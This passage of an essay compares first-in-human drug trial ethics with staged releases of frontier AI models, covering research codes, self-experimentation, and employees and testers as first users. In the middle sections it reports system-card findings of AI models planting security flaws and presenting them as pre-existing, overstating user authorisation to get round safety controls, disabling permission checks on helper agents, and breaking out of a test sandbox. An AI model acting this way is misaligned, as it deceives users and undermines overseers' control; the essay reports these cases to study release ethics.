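# Who should use a new frontier AI system first? Lessons from first-in-human trial ethics

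## How first-in-human trials and staged AI releases work

A first-in-human trial is the first study in which researchers try a new drug, device or procedure on people, mainly to learn whether it is safe. In a staged release, a company gives a new AI system first to a few users, or with limited abilities, and widens access in steps. First-in-human trials have been regulated for decades, while a handful of AI companies have improvised staged releases since 2019. In both cases, laboratory testing leaves some uncertainty that can be reduced only by letting people use the new product or procedure. The first users take on a risk that later users are partly spared, and sometimes get an advantage that later users have to wait for.

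In June 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, gave about 20 partners approved by the US government access to GPT-5.6 Sol, its most powerful model at the time, in a restricted preview (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*). Harvey (2026) wrote in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Arrived with a New Kind of Release Gate* that one question the preview raised was who gets powerful models first.

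In 2023 the philosopher Moti Mizrahi compared AI releases with drug testing in *Don’t let tech companies use us as guinea pigs*, an article in The Hill. He criticized the phrase "gradual iterative deployment", used by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, by imagining a drug company that promised to deal with a drug's known safety problems by selling it gradually. Mizrahi argued that AI companies should first test their products on informed volunteers in a controlled setting. Medicine also exposes people gradually, as his own account of trial phases shows, but each step requires a written plan, a committee's approval, and participants who have agreed to take part.

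### From animals to the first person

Drug developers first test a drug on cells and animals. Animal studies show which organs the drug damages and at what dose, and the developer uses those results to work out a starting dose for people, with a wide safety margin. Before testing the drug on people, the developer generally needs permission from a drug regulator and from an independent ethics committee, known in the United States as an institutional review board.

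A first-in-human trial is always a phase I trial, the earliest stage of human drug testing, but a phase I trial may also study a drug that people have already taken, for instance to see how food changes its absorption. In first-in-human trials, researchers want to find the safe dose range for further development, and they typically give doses too low to treat anything, as van Kempen, de Vries and colleagues (2025) explain in *Who should be included in first-in-human trials?*. They begin with a very low dose, raise it only after watching each group, and take repeated blood samples to measure how the body absorbs the drug, breaks it down and clears it (its pharmacokinetics). Researchers mostly test whether the drug works in phases II and III, which enrol more people, and monitoring continues after approval.

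Participants have little reason to expect that the trial will make them better. Van Kempen and colleagues found little scientific evidence of therapeutic benefit, because most first-in-human trials demonstrate neither safety nor efficacy. Some researchers adjust their designs to improve the odds of benefit, for example by raising doses faster, but this does not make the trial a treatment. Many participants believe that it is one, an error that bioethicists call the therapeutic misconception. The trials can also be dangerous. In 1999, 18-year-old Jesse Gelsinger died in a first-in-human trial of a gene therapy, and his death still shapes the debate about whom researchers may enrol.

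Researchers can run a first-in-human trial with healthy volunteers or with patients. Healthy volunteers do not have the disease and cannot expect a medical benefit, but their results are easier to interpret because they have no other illnesses or medicines to confuse them. Researchers can also keep them in a clinic all day and draw blood more often than would be acceptable with sick people. Van Kempen and colleagues list 33 reasons for preferring healthy volunteers to patients, and 17 of those are about efficiency, such as cheaper trials, quicker recruitment and fewer dropouts.

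One argument for starting with patients, made in 15 of the publications in the review, is that healthy volunteers face disproportionate risk because they have nothing medical to gain. Another common concern, raised in 12, is that results from healthy people may not apply to patients. Sometimes the drug's target exists only in people with the disease. With an implanted stimulator, the level that is safe in a healthy person may differ from the level that relieves a patient's symptoms, so a trial in healthy people would add risk and reveal little. In practice, developers mostly start with healthy volunteers for ordinary pills and with patients for highly toxic cancer drugs, gene therapies and implants.

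### The rules of research ethics

Scandals led to most of the rules. Resnik (2009), in *The clinical investigator-subject relationship*, traces the protections of the 1970s to the Nazi experiments on concentration camp prisoners; the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated; and the Willowbrook experiments, in which researchers infected disabled children with hepatitis. Each code addresses the abuses that prompted it and tends to cover other problems in little detail.

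The judges who convicted Nazi doctors set out *The Nuremberg Code* in 1947. Its ten points require voluntary consent and animal results before human experiments, let participants stop at any time, and oblige the scientist in charge to end the experiment if injury or death becomes likely. They also forbid experiments that researchers have reason to think will kill or disable someone, except perhaps where the experimenting physicians are also subjects. They do not cover fair selection of participants or independent review.

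The World Medical Association adopted the Declaration of Helsinki in 1964 and last revised it in 2024. Under the current text, researchers may never put the search for knowledge above the rights and interests of individual participants, and an independent committee must approve the research. In the 2024 revision, vulnerability can depend on a person's circumstances, and researchers must weigh the harm of excluding vulnerable people against the harm of including them.

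A US national commission wrote *The Belmont Report* in 1979 and based it on three principles. Respect for persons means treating people as capable of deciding for themselves and protecting those who are less able to. Beneficence means avoiding harm, maximizing possible benefits and minimizing possible harms. Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who receives its benefits, and is the principle most relevant to who should be exposed first. *The Belmont Report* notes that in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, poor patients on public wards served as research subjects while private patients got most of the improved care. It therefore says researchers should select adults before children and, when a risky study offers no treatment, should turn to less burdened groups before people already burdened by illness or by living in an institution.

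The Belmont Report also distinguishes research from practice, which determines whether these duties apply. It defines research as activity designed to test a hypothesis and add to generalisable knowledge, and practice as activity aimed solely at the good of an individual patient or client. Any activity with an element of research needs review. A staged AI release is hard to classify because the company wants to learn from its early users, which sounds like research, but also wants to serve them and sell to them. In a footnote, the commission declined to make policy on "social experimentation" because its problems might differ substantially from those of biomedical and behavioural research. Putting a powerful general-purpose system into offices, schools and software networks is arguably social experimentation. The Belmont principles therefore apply to AI releases only by analogy, and anyone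 who uses them needs to justify applying each one.

The framework that later writers use most came in 2000, when Emanuel, Wendler and Grady published *What Makes Clinical Research Ethical?*. They objected to the habit of treating informed consent as the whole of research ethics and proposed seven requirements:

1. Social or scientific value: the study must promise better health or useful knowledge.
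2. Scientific validity: its methods must be able to deliver that knowledge.
3. Fair participant selection: the aims of the study, together with its risks and benefits, must determine who takes part.
4. A favourable risk-benefit ratio: researchers must minimise risks and enhance benefits, and the benefits to participants and society must outweigh the risks or be proportionate to them.
5. Independent review: people with no stake in the study must be able to approve, amend or stop it.
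6. Informed consent: participants must understand the study and join it voluntarily.
7. Respect for participants: they may withdraw, researchers protect their privacy and watch over their welfare, and they learn about new risks and about the results.

The requirements of fair selection can conflict. The scientific goals of the study come first. Researchers may not choose people because they are easy to reach or find it hard to refuse, and may exclude people only for a good scientific reason or because they are especially susceptible to harm. Efficiency cannot override fairness, which is in tension with the many efficiency arguments for using healthy volunteers. Within the limits set by the science, researchers should choose participants to lower risk and raise benefit, and should exclude anyone who faces substantially more danger than the others. Finally, Emanuel and colleagues want the groups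 that bear the risks to be, as far as possible, the same groups that stand to benefit. They allow exceptions, since a healthy control subject may never need the drug.

Researchers must not steer vulnerable people into risky studies or favour the rich and powerful for promising ones. Phase I trials and staged AI releases probably differ most in which of these dangers is greater. In phase I trials it is the first, because a place in the trial is mostly a burden. With AI it is the second, because companies compete for early access to a strong model, and a place among the first 20 users may be worth a great deal.

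The risk-benefit requirement is also hard to apply to Phase I trials. When a participant can expect no medical benefit, reviewers must weigh that person's risk against the knowledge other people gain, and Emanuel and colleagues concede that no settled method exists for doing so. *When Is Social Value Proportionate to Research Risks?*, which calls the seven requirements the most prominent framework, also describes an absolute limit on net risk, the amount by which a participant's risk exceeds their potential benefit. Researchers may not offer even a willing and competent adult a trial that would predictably kill them, however valuable the knowledge.

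### How companies release an AI system

In 2026, companies usually give people access to a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) in five steps, though they sometimes merge or skip some. The first step is internal deployment, in which the company's own staff use the model, often to write code and run experiments. Outside testers get access next, typically government institutes and specialist firms that look for dangerous abilities and ways around the safeguards. The third group is trusted partners, which are organisations that the developer, a government or both have vetted for early access. Paying customers follow, including businesses that build the model into their own software through a programming interface, or API. Everyone else gets access last, including people who use a free version.

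By the medical definition, the first-in-human use of an AI system is internal deployment, well before the public launch, because employees are the first people to rely on the system for real work. The later release to trusted partners attracts more attention and looks more like a phase I trial from outside, since a small chosen group gets access before a large one, but by then employees have been using the system for some time.

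The GPT-5.6 release is an unusually detailed example of the trusted-partner step. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6*, reported that OpenAI offered what it called a small group of trusted partners a preview of three variants, including its most powerful and its most affordable models yet. Earlier models had gone straight to the public. McNeal (2026), in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*, attributed the change to recommendations from the administration, which had recently issued an executive order calling on certain AI companies to voluntarily submit new models for government review. Altman reportedly told staff that the government would approve access customer by customer. Free Press Journal, in *OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Rollout To Trusted Partners Following US Government Request*, reported that the company planned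 to open the models to users of ChatGPT, the API and its coding tool Codex within weeks, and that it opposed making such previews a permanent requirement.

Washington was an outside body with a say over who went first, but its job was close to the reverse of an ethics committee's. An ethics committee examines a study plan to protect the participants, whereas Washington examined the participants themselves. The worry behind its request was security, which mostly means protecting everyone else from what a user might do with the model.

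A developer can separately stage the strength of the model, the number of users, and the functions it permits. OpenAI staged strength with GPT-2, an early text generator that it published in four sizes between February and November 2019, smallest first. With GPT-5.6 it staged the number of users, and held back even the cheaper variants. A developer can stage functions by giving people the full model with some uses switched off, such as fine-tuning (further training on a customer's own data) or the ability to act on the internet. Because these choices are independent, an outsider learns very little from the term "limited release" alone. For example, twenty organisations could do more damage with an unrestricted model than a million people could with a weak one.

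AI does not yet have an accepted equivalent of the medical codes. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that most AI risk standards predate frontier systems and deal with narrow ones, that stable scientific consensus is lacking, and that some new safety practices conflict with established risk management. These problems matter most when a developer is deciding whether to release a model. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin et al., 2024) argues that deciding whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable takes moral as well as technical judgement. Developers of general-purpose AI cannot look up the acceptable threshold in an approved standard, as engineers in a mature industry may be able to. Gipiškis and colleagues do not think a developer's safety team or managers should settle the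 moral part alone.

### Medicine's arguments about who goes first

Medicine's codes also leave a lot open. They describe bad reasons for choosing someone but offer much less guidance on whom to choose. The best guide to that question is a systematic review of reasons by van Kempen and colleagues at Leiden University Medical Center in the Netherlands. This type of review collects arguments from the literature, as other reviews collect measurements. The team searched their university library and six databases covering medicine, philosophy and general scholarship, last updating the database search in January 2025. They found 2,602 publications and 204 books. After screening these and following up citations, they kept 80 publications that each gave at least one reason for or against including some group in a first-in-human trial. They left out the wider literature on phase I trials, some of which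 may also apply.

The team found 181 reasons in the 80 publications. They sorted them by the population they concerned: healthy volunteers, patients in general, patients with less advanced disease, patients with more advanced disease, vulnerable populations, and diverse participant groups. They also sorted them by theme: non-maleficence (avoiding harm), beneficence (doing good), scientific value, efficiency, respect for persons, and justice.

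These numbers show how often authors used an argument. The team did not grade the arguments, partly because no accepted tool for doing so exists, so the review is a good survey of what people in medicine have argued but does not show which arguments are sound. Much of what the team found was weak. One publication advised against enrolling patients with advanced disease for "medical reasons" without saying what they were. Most authors never named the moral theory or method they were relying on. Many justified including a group by saying its members might benefit, although such trials can rarely benefit them. Authors also disagreed about who counts as vulnerable.

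Set beside the steps of an AI release, the medical arguments suggest four answers to the question of who should go first.

One answer is that the people who understand the risk should use the system first. In AI, these are the developer's own staff and expert testers. The Leiden review has no category for researchers who enrol themselves, so medical support for this answer has to come from the long history of self-experimentation and the Nuremberg Code's exception for physicians who serve as subjects in their own experiments.

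Another option is to start with the people who have the most to gain. This is the familiar argument for running first-in-human trials in patients rather than healthy volunteers, and some versions of it favour the sickest patients. It is also the reasoning behind Project Glasswing, in which the AI company Anthropic gave organisations that defend widely used software early access to a new AI system.

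Others would choose a group that resembles the eventual users, arguing that results from unusual people don't reliably apply to ordinary ones. The Leiden team found no published reason against diverse groups as such, but it found 23 reasons for excluding vulnerable people and 20 for including them.

The remaining answer is that no hand-picked group should have the system to itself for long. Medicine is least helpful here, because few people want to be the first to take an untested drug. The Belmont Report comes closest, warning that researchers should not offer potentially beneficial studies only to patients they favour. That warning applies to far more cases in AI, because the first users of a new model may get a head start on their competitors.

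## The view that those who understand the risk should go first

The best-known argument for starting with people who understand the risk comes from the philosopher Hans Jonas. In 1966 the anaesthetist Henry Beecher published examples of unethical experiments by respected American researchers. Two years later the American Academy of Arts and Sciences invited Jonas to discuss human experimentation at a conference. The subject was new to him, according to Humanum Review's *Treating the Body as a Thing*. He published his essay, "Philosophical Reflections on Experimenting with Human Subjects", in 1969.

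### Jonas's order of recruitment

Jonas denied that people have a duty to be research subjects. He thought a society may demand sacrifices when its survival is at stake, as in a severe epidemic, but he regarded ordinary medical progress as optional. He believed future generations have a right to an unplundered planet but not to new cures. Researchers must therefore ask for volunteers, and Jonas wanted to settle whom they should ask first.

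Jonas's answer depends on his objection to using a person in an experiment, which is that the person becomes a kind of thing. A soldier who follows dangerous orders is still doing something, whereas an experimental subject mostly submits while other people act on them. Jonas did not think a signed form could fix this, because people sign for money or to please their doctor. In his view, subjects keep their dignity only if they adopt the aim of the research as their own, which he called identification.

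Researchers therefore come first. They chose the aim, know what might go wrong, and need no persuading. There are too few of them for most studies, so Jonas would next approach "the most highly motivated, the most highly educated, and the least 'captive'" members of the community. People who understand less, care less about the aim, or would find it harder to refuse come later, and researchers need a stronger justification with each step down the order. Jonas put hospital patients low in the order because they depend on their doctors, and he would allow experiments on them only when the research concerns their own disease.

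Jonas knew that his rule reverses the order in which researchers would find it convenient to recruit. A researcher in a hurry wants subjects who are numerous, nearby and likely to agree, which for much of the twentieth century meant prisoners, ward patients and children in institutions. They were easy to recruit for the same reasons that made their agreement doubtful. Jonas's rule would instead put some of society's scarcest and least replaceable people at risk. He accepted this as noblesse oblige, the idea that privilege brings obligations, and accepted that research would be slower.

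Drug companies have not adopted Jonas's order. Fisher and Walker (2019), in *Advancing Ethics and Policy for Healthy‐Volunteer Research through a Model‐Organism Framework*, report that phase I trials in the United States often enrol unemployed or underemployed people and typically attract economically disadvantaged minority men, some of whom treat trials as a full-time job. These volunteers are experienced, but they enrol mainly for the money. Fisher and Walker add that the benefit to society is more abstract for these volunteers than for patients, who can identify with future sufferers from the same disease. By Jonas's standards, companies should approach such volunteers late and reluctantly.

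Fethe, in *Beyond voluntary consent*, defended Jonas's claim that nobody has a duty to volunteer but argued against giving priority to people who identify with the project. One difficulty with this priority is that commitment can distort judgement. A researcher who has spent ten years on a drug understands it better than anyone but may be the last to believe it is dangerous. Another is that Jonas wrote as though understanding, identification and freedom usually go together. They do in a professor who tests a drug on himself, but a junior employee of the same professor may understand the drug well and still have very little freedom to refuse.

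### Researchers who experimented on themselves

Medical researchers have a long record of going first. In 1900 the US Army sent a board of doctors led by Walter Reed to Cuba to find out how yellow fever spreads. They suspected mosquitoes, had no animal to test the idea on, and agreed to experiment on themselves. James Carroll let an infected mosquito bite him in August and nearly died. Jesse Lazear, who looked after the mosquitoes, caught the disease in September and died. Reed, who had been in Washington at the time, then built a camp for controlled experiments and recruited soldiers and Spanish immigrants, offering the immigrants gold under a written contract. Although the doctors had gone first, most of the convincing evidence came from these recruits, who ranked lower in Jonas's order.

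In 1929 Werner Forssmann, a German surgeon in training, pushed a thin tube through a vein in his arm and walked to the X-ray room to prove it had reached his heart. His chief had forbidden the experiment. Forssmann needed a nurse, Gerda Ditzen, to get the equipment, and she offered to be the subject. He strapped her to the table, pretended to begin, and operated on himself instead. His method led to modern heart catheterisation, and he shared a Nobel Prize in 1956.

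Barry Marshall, an Australian doctor, drank a culture of the bacterium now called *Helicobacter pylori* in 1984, after he had failed to infect animals with it. He fell ill within days, and samples from his stomach showed inflammation. The experiment showed that the bacterium could inflame a healthy stomach. He did not develop an ulcer, so other studies had to establish that the bacterium caused ulcers. Marshall shared a Nobel Prize in 2005.

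These cases are famous partly because they worked, so they are weak evidence of how often self-experiments fail. Some of their features do support Jonas's argument: the main danger was to the experimenter's own body, the effects appeared within days, and each man knew what to look for.

The Nuremberg Code may allow such cases through an exception for physicians who "also serve as subjects." One justification for the exception is that competent adults may risk their own lives for an aim they fully understand. Another is that doctors willing to take the drug have probably judged its danger honestly. Neither fits the wording very well, because "also" implies that other people are in the experiment, and a doctor's courage does not make the drug safer for those people. The Declaration of Helsinki and the Belmont Report contain no such exception.

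### Ellen Roche and the position of employees

The main objection to Jonas's order is that the people who know most about a study often work for the person running it. In spring 2001, Ellen Roche, a 24-year-old technician at the Johns Hopkins Asthma and Allergy Center in Baltimore, joined a study there as a healthy volunteer. The study examined the reflex that protects healthy lungs from asthma attacks. A doctor had found her name in a registry of past study participants and telephoned her.

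Roche inhaled hexamethonium, a drug doctors had used to treat high blood pressure in the 1950s and 1960s. A few earlier researchers had given it by inhalation, so this was not a first-in-human trial, but the US drug regulator had never approved inhaling it. She developed a cough, went into intensive care on 9 May, and died on 2 June.

The US Office for Human Research Protections (2001), which oversees federally funded research on people, sent a team to Hopkins in July. It found that neither the investigators nor the ethics committee had obtained published evidence linking hexamethonium to lung damage, although they could have found it through a routine database search or in a recent textbook. The researchers had bought the chemical from a laboratory supplier, labeled as not for use as a drug. They changed the solution and the inhaling device without the committee's approval. The consent form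 called hexamethonium a "medication" and did not mention possible lung damage.

Roche was the third person to inhale the drug. The first person had a cough, shortness of breath and reduced lung function for eight days. The investigators did not report this promptly, and they gave the drug to others before the symptoms had cleared. The office suspended nearly all federally funded research on people at Hopkins. PBS's *Research Halt* put the total at 2,400 experiments with 15,000 participants. The office began to lift the suspension within days, on condition that Hopkins reviewed its studies again.

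None of the office's seven findings about the study concerned Roche's job. Hopkins took up that question itself, with a committee on employees and students as research subjects. *Knapp appoints committee to investigate research ethics* (Gitlin, 2002) quotes a committee member, the psychologist Michael McCloskey, who described how an employee asked to join a supervisor's own study might agree for fear of losing the job. There is no evidence that anyone threatened Roche, but a supervisor does not need to make threats, because employees know who decides on their pay, promotions and references.

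Employees are well informed because they belong to the organisation, but belonging to it also makes it hard for them to refuse. They know its methods and its people, hear about problems that consent forms leave out, and often believe in the work. They also have more to lose by refusing than a stranger who answers an advertisement. In Jonas's terms, they rank high on understanding and identification but low on freedom. His case for researchers going first is strongest for the person who designed the study, and it does not automatically extend to every employee.

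Roche's case also weakens the claim that insiders understand the risk. She worked in a centre full of lung specialists, yet the people running the study had missed the key evidence. Insiders can know only what their organisation has made the effort to find out. The investigators' commitment to the project did not help either. According to a later account in a medical ethics journal, the lead researcher attributed the first volunteer's symptoms to a cold.

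The Hopkins committee was also considering students, who could earn extra credit by joining psychology experiments. McCloskey told Gitlin that the students needed another way to earn it, such as writing a paper, that took the same amount of work. This is a good test for employees too, because permission to decline is worth little if declining leaves them worse off.

A separate, scientific objection is that staff are unlike the people who will use the product later. Fisher and Walker compare healthy volunteers in phase I trials to laboratory animals because both stand in for patients they do not resemble, eat a standard diet and live in confinement. Engineers at an AI company are also unusual in that they know how to word a request, expect the model to make mistakes, and often ask for code.

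### Staff as the first users of a new AI system

Companies give a new model to their own staff first, which follows the first step of Jonas's order, though they did not adopt the practice for his reasons. They do it because the model is useful and already available to them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind Project Glasswing, gives the clearest public account of how this happens. A system card is a developer's description of a model's abilities, tests and risks.

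Anthropic previously let staff use a new model as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. The abilities of Mythos Preview worried the company enough to add a step. For 24 hours, Anthropic let only a small group test the model and kept it out of the company's agentic tools, which let a model act on its own, for example by editing and running code. A team of specialists ran about a dozen checks in parallel. They replayed a week of real coding requests from staff, looked for signs that the model was hiding its abilities, and tried to get it to steal the company's cryptographic keys or its own weights (the numbers that make up the model). Research leaders reviewed the results and opened the model to staff on 24 February, six weeks before Anthropic published the card.

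Anthropic said the check was meant to reduce the risk that a misaligned model, one with aims its developers did not intend, would act against the company from inside its systems. An ethics committee would have asked what the model might do to the people using it, and whether they had agreed to that. The reviewers also worked for the developer, whereas Emanuel and colleagues would have given the decision to people with no stake in the result. Even so, the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* called the new review an important detail that others had overlooked.

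The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. Anthropic later reported that the check had missed the most concerning behaviour, which appeared only once staff were using the model under monitoring. The testers had not tried enough long tasks, many of the worst behaviours were rare, and a one-day deadline led people to look for blatant failures. With only a few testers, the check also covered fewer of the situations that arise in ordinary use. Phase I trials involve the same trade-off, since exposing a small group is safer but provides less information.

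Staff use revealed a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions of the model. Anthropic changed its training several times in response and judged the final version greatly improved, though not free of the problem. Small pilots with outside partners produced no reports of serious incidents. This is good evidence for letting insiders go first, because staff used the worst versions of the model and the partners who came later received a better one.

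This is weaker evidence that staff noticed the danger because they understood it. In their feedback, they mostly complained that the model was overeager and kept working on a task when it should have waited for a person. Automated monitoring found some of the rarer behaviour. When asked to find security flaws, for example, early versions occasionally planted a flaw in the software and presented it as one that was already there. Anthropic saw clearly dishonest behaviour of this kind in fewer than two in a million of the model's responses. An engineer who carefully read a thousand responses would have had at most about a 0.2% chance of seeing one.

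In practice, engineers may not read that many of a new model's outputs carefully. A passage from the model's system card, highlighted in the forum post *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, describes how staff came to use the model widely, often with more freedom to act and less human involvement than they had allowed earlier models. Another passage, reproduced in *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card*, explains that users have an incentive to do this because they get more out of a capable model by supervising it less. Drug trials have no real equivalent. Researchers do not take less blood from volunteers because the drug seems to be going well, and if they did, they would lose the information they were running the trial to get.

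The same pattern appeared later in the year. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that monitoring of staff use caught rare cases in which the model worked around safety controls, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases it launched helper agents with their permission checks switched off. These made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, and the model was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue an aim of its own.

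### What the rules require, and whether staff can decline

Until recently, the law barely addressed internal use. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues wrote in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (April 2025) that governance of internal deployment appeared to be absent. Their team, mostly at the research organisation Apollo Research, read more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union. In most of them, a court or regulator could interpret "deploy" to cover more than a public or commercial release, and some definitions explicitly mentioned internal use. But laws that could be interpreted this way offer weak protection until someone enforces them.

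California has since gone further with its Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which took effect in January 2026. The act requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, and to send summaries of those assessments to the state. The European Union's AI Act is looser on internal use. Its preamble exempts a model that a company uses purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

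Neither law treats employees as research subjects. The California act addresses disasters, and Anthropic gives more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage in one incident as examples of what counts under its compliance framework. If a new model deletes a month of an engineer's work or puts a confidential file on a public web page, the harm is far smaller. California also protects some employees who report serious dangers, but reporting a danger is different from declining to be exposed to it. American workplace safety law gives employees a right to refuse work only in narrow circumstances, such as an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

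Developers have published little about whether staff can decline to use a new model. A formal right to do so would probably change little. If a company's tools run on the new model and colleagues work faster with it, an engineer who keeps using the old one will look slow, even if nobody says so. McCloskey's test suggests that a real choice would require that the older model stay available, that managers not count its use against anyone, and that someone other than the engineer's manager handle the request. Most engineers would probably still choose the new model. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview was broadly popular with its staff.

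That popularity is a difference from Roche's situation. She took on a risk for other people's benefit, while an AI developer's staff get a better tool before anyone else has it. Stix and colleagues call this privileged access and worry that a company could, for example, use its best model to build the next one and widen its lead over competitors. They propose that companies sort staff into tiers, with access based on need and possibly security clearance, and set up an oversight board for internal deployment. The tiers would keep out people who might misuse the model or don't need it, but they aren't designed to protect people who would rather not use it.

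### Outside testers

After the researchers, Jonas would turn to well-informed outsiders who share the aim and are free to refuse. Expert AI testers fit this description well. Anthropic gave government organisations and other outside groups access to Mythos Preview, and they tested it for risks such as cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation and help with weapons. Specialists in biology and chemistry tested how much it could help someone make a weapon. In one trial, people with doctorates in biology used it to write plans for a biological catastrophe. Experts assessed the plans and found critical flaws in every one.

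Specialists at a government institute do not work for the AI company, so it cannot fire them for refusing an assignment. Jonas would have good reason to put them ahead of the company's junior staff. Specialist firms are less independent than they look, because they can test an unreleased model only with the developer's permission, and the developer may withhold its next model from a firm that is difficult.

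Outside experts also see things that staff miss. Anthropic reported that a testing partner watched Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain the model, and read files outside it. The company rated the incident low severity.

Developers also use crowd workers, who do short paid tasks through online platforms. Anthropic uses them to compare answers, evaluate safety and carry out adversarial testing (trying to make a model misbehave). It says that it works only with platforms that share its belief in fair pay, and that its contracts include wellness standards for workers. The September card repeats this almost word for word. These commitments do not show how the workers fared. A crowd worker who needs the next task has much more in common with the people Jonas wanted researchers to approach last than with a government scientist, even if the two type similar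 requests.

The main personal risk to testers is psychological. A tester may spend days asking a model for descriptions of child abuse, torture or suicide, and reading the answers. Some also work with a more dangerous version than the public will get. For its biology and chemistry tests, Anthropic gave experts a version of Mythos Preview without its usual safeguards, so that refusals would not hide what the model could do.

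Pendse, Gergle and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Testing AI Tests Us* that this work can harm mental health in its own way, because testers have to play a malicious person and draw out harmful material. They compare it with the work of actors, therapists, conflict photographers and content moderators, professions that have developed ways to look after their members. They base their argument on these comparisons, not on a measured rate of harm among AI testers.

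The best-known reports of actual harm concern data labelling, a job related to testing. In January 2023 TIME reported that workers in Kenya employed by the contractor Sama had labelled descriptions of sexual abuse and violence so that OpenAI could train a filter, and that they took home less than two dollars an hour. One said he had recurring visions after reading a description of a man having sex with a dog in front of a child. These workers were sorting existing text, not testing a new model, so their experience shows that such material can harm people but can't be used to estimate how often it harms testers. Studies that follow testers over time would be easy to run, and developers could pay for them.

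Informed consent should be easier for AI testers than for participants in a first-in-human trial. A developer can tell testers fairly precisely what kinds of material to expect, offer a sample, and let them skip a category, whereas nobody could tell the first person to take a new drug exactly what it would do to them. Fisher and Walker point out that phase I researchers set out to induce harm in healthy people to learn what dose the body tolerates. Testers are in a similar position because a successful test produces disturbing output, so a developer cannot treat their distress as an unforeseen accident.

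### When insiders are the right people to go first

Jonas's order works best when the harm falls on the user and the user would notice it. Marshall's experiment is close to ideal, since he risked his own stomach and knew within days that something was wrong. Many faults in a new AI system at work are like this, such as when the code does not run, or the model fails to follow an instruction or deletes a file that the engineer wanted to keep. Staff can spot these faults quickly, describe them to the people who can fix them, and undo most of the damage, so it is better for everyone if staff find them before customers do.

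Letting insiders go first works less well for harms they are badly placed to see. Most engineers will not notice a problem that occurs twice in a million responses, so developers need automated monitoring however expert their staff are. Other harms depend on who is using the system. A software engineer who uses a model for code all day will not learn how it answers a lonely teenager. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview for its effect on users' wellbeing, but put the results in an appendix because so few people were going to have the model. That was sensible for a small release to security teams, but such tests would still be needed before a public release, even after a long period of trouble-free staff use.

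This view fails when the harm falls on somebody else. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview very occasionally shared confidential information with an employee by putting it on a web page that outsiders could open. The employee may have been happy with the result, but any harm would have fallen on whoever the information was about. A model that breaks out of a test and into another company's network harms people who never joined the test, however well the testers understood the danger. In 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations.

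This also removes much of the reassurance that self-experimentation used to give. A doctor who swallows a new drug risks their own health on the belief that it is safe, which gives other people some reason to trust that belief. Engineers who turn on a new AI system risk some of their own work, but mostly their employer's network and other people's data. Their willingness to use it shows that they find it useful, but gives others little reason to think it is safe. An AI company can fairly ask its staff to look for faults that would harm only them, provided that they can refuse, but their agreement does not permit the company to put anyone else at risk.

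## The view that those with most to gain should go first

Jonas put hospital patients low in his order because they depend on their doctors. Many later writers would start with them, because a patient, unlike a healthy volunteer, has some chance of benefiting from the drug.

Many of these writers add that very ill patients have the least to lose, since the disease will probably kill them if the drug does not. But the patients with the most to gain are not always those with the least to lose. Someone in the early stages of a disease may gain years if the drug works and lose years if it does harm, while a dying patient may have little at stake either way.

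### The case for starting with the sickest patients

Van Kempen and colleagues found 30 reasons to prefer patients with more advanced disease and 36 to prefer patients with less advanced disease. The table lists some of the main reasons and the number of publications that used each.

| For patients with advanced disease | Publications | Against | Publications |
|---|---|---|---|
| They have the least to lose | 21 | They more easily mistake the trial for treatment | 15 |
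| They face a lower relative risk | 14 | Their data are poorer | 14 |
| Healthier patients face a higher relative risk | 11 | Illness may affect their capacity to consent | 12 |
| They may benefit | 7 | They have less to gain | 11 |
| It may be their last chance to join promising research | 7 | They could still suffer serious losses | 4 |

"Least to lose" appeared in more publications than any other reason in the review. It compares a patient's prospects in the trial with their prospects outside it, so it can hold even if the drug does nothing. This is an advantage because first-in-human trials rarely help anyone.

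Critics reply that a dying patient can still lose a lot. A drug may spoil weeks that would have been comfortable, interrupt a treatment that was easing symptoms, or keep the patient out of a later trial with better odds. The general point that dying patients can suffer serious losses appears in only four publications, but it is hard to dispute. A person with three months left may care about them more than a healthy person cares about the last three months of a long life.

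The objection about data is more practical. Very ill patients are more likely to have other illnesses and take other medicines, which makes their results harder to interpret. In early trials of pig hearts, some patients may die whether or not they get the transplant. Researchers also cannot observe an effect that takes ten years to appear in someone who will live for one. Some writers see this short life expectancy as a reason to choose these patients when the main worry is delayed harm, because they are unlikely to live long enough to suffer it. That protects the first participants, but any delayed harm would then first appear in later patients.

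The two sides also disagree on the factual question of whether patients with advanced disease have more or less to gain. The answer probably varies by disease. Some evidence from heart medicine suggests that a treatment worked better in advanced cases, while in other fields a badly damaged body may no longer respond. Researchers therefore cannot judge from severity alone who has the most to gain.

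### Why Jesse Gelsinger's trial enrolled adults

The trial in which Jesse Gelsinger died is the best-known test of the argument, because its investigators considered starting with the sickest patients and decided against it. Gelsinger had a shortage of ornithine transcarbamylase (OTC), a liver enzyme that helps the body get rid of ammonia, which damages the brain when it builds up. Boys born with no working enzyme fall into a coma within days. Steinbrook reports in *The Gelsinger Case* that only about half of babies with the disease reach age five without a liver transplant, and that many survivors have profound mental impairment. People with a partial deficiency can reduce the danger with a low-protein diet and medicines, but these work imperfectly.

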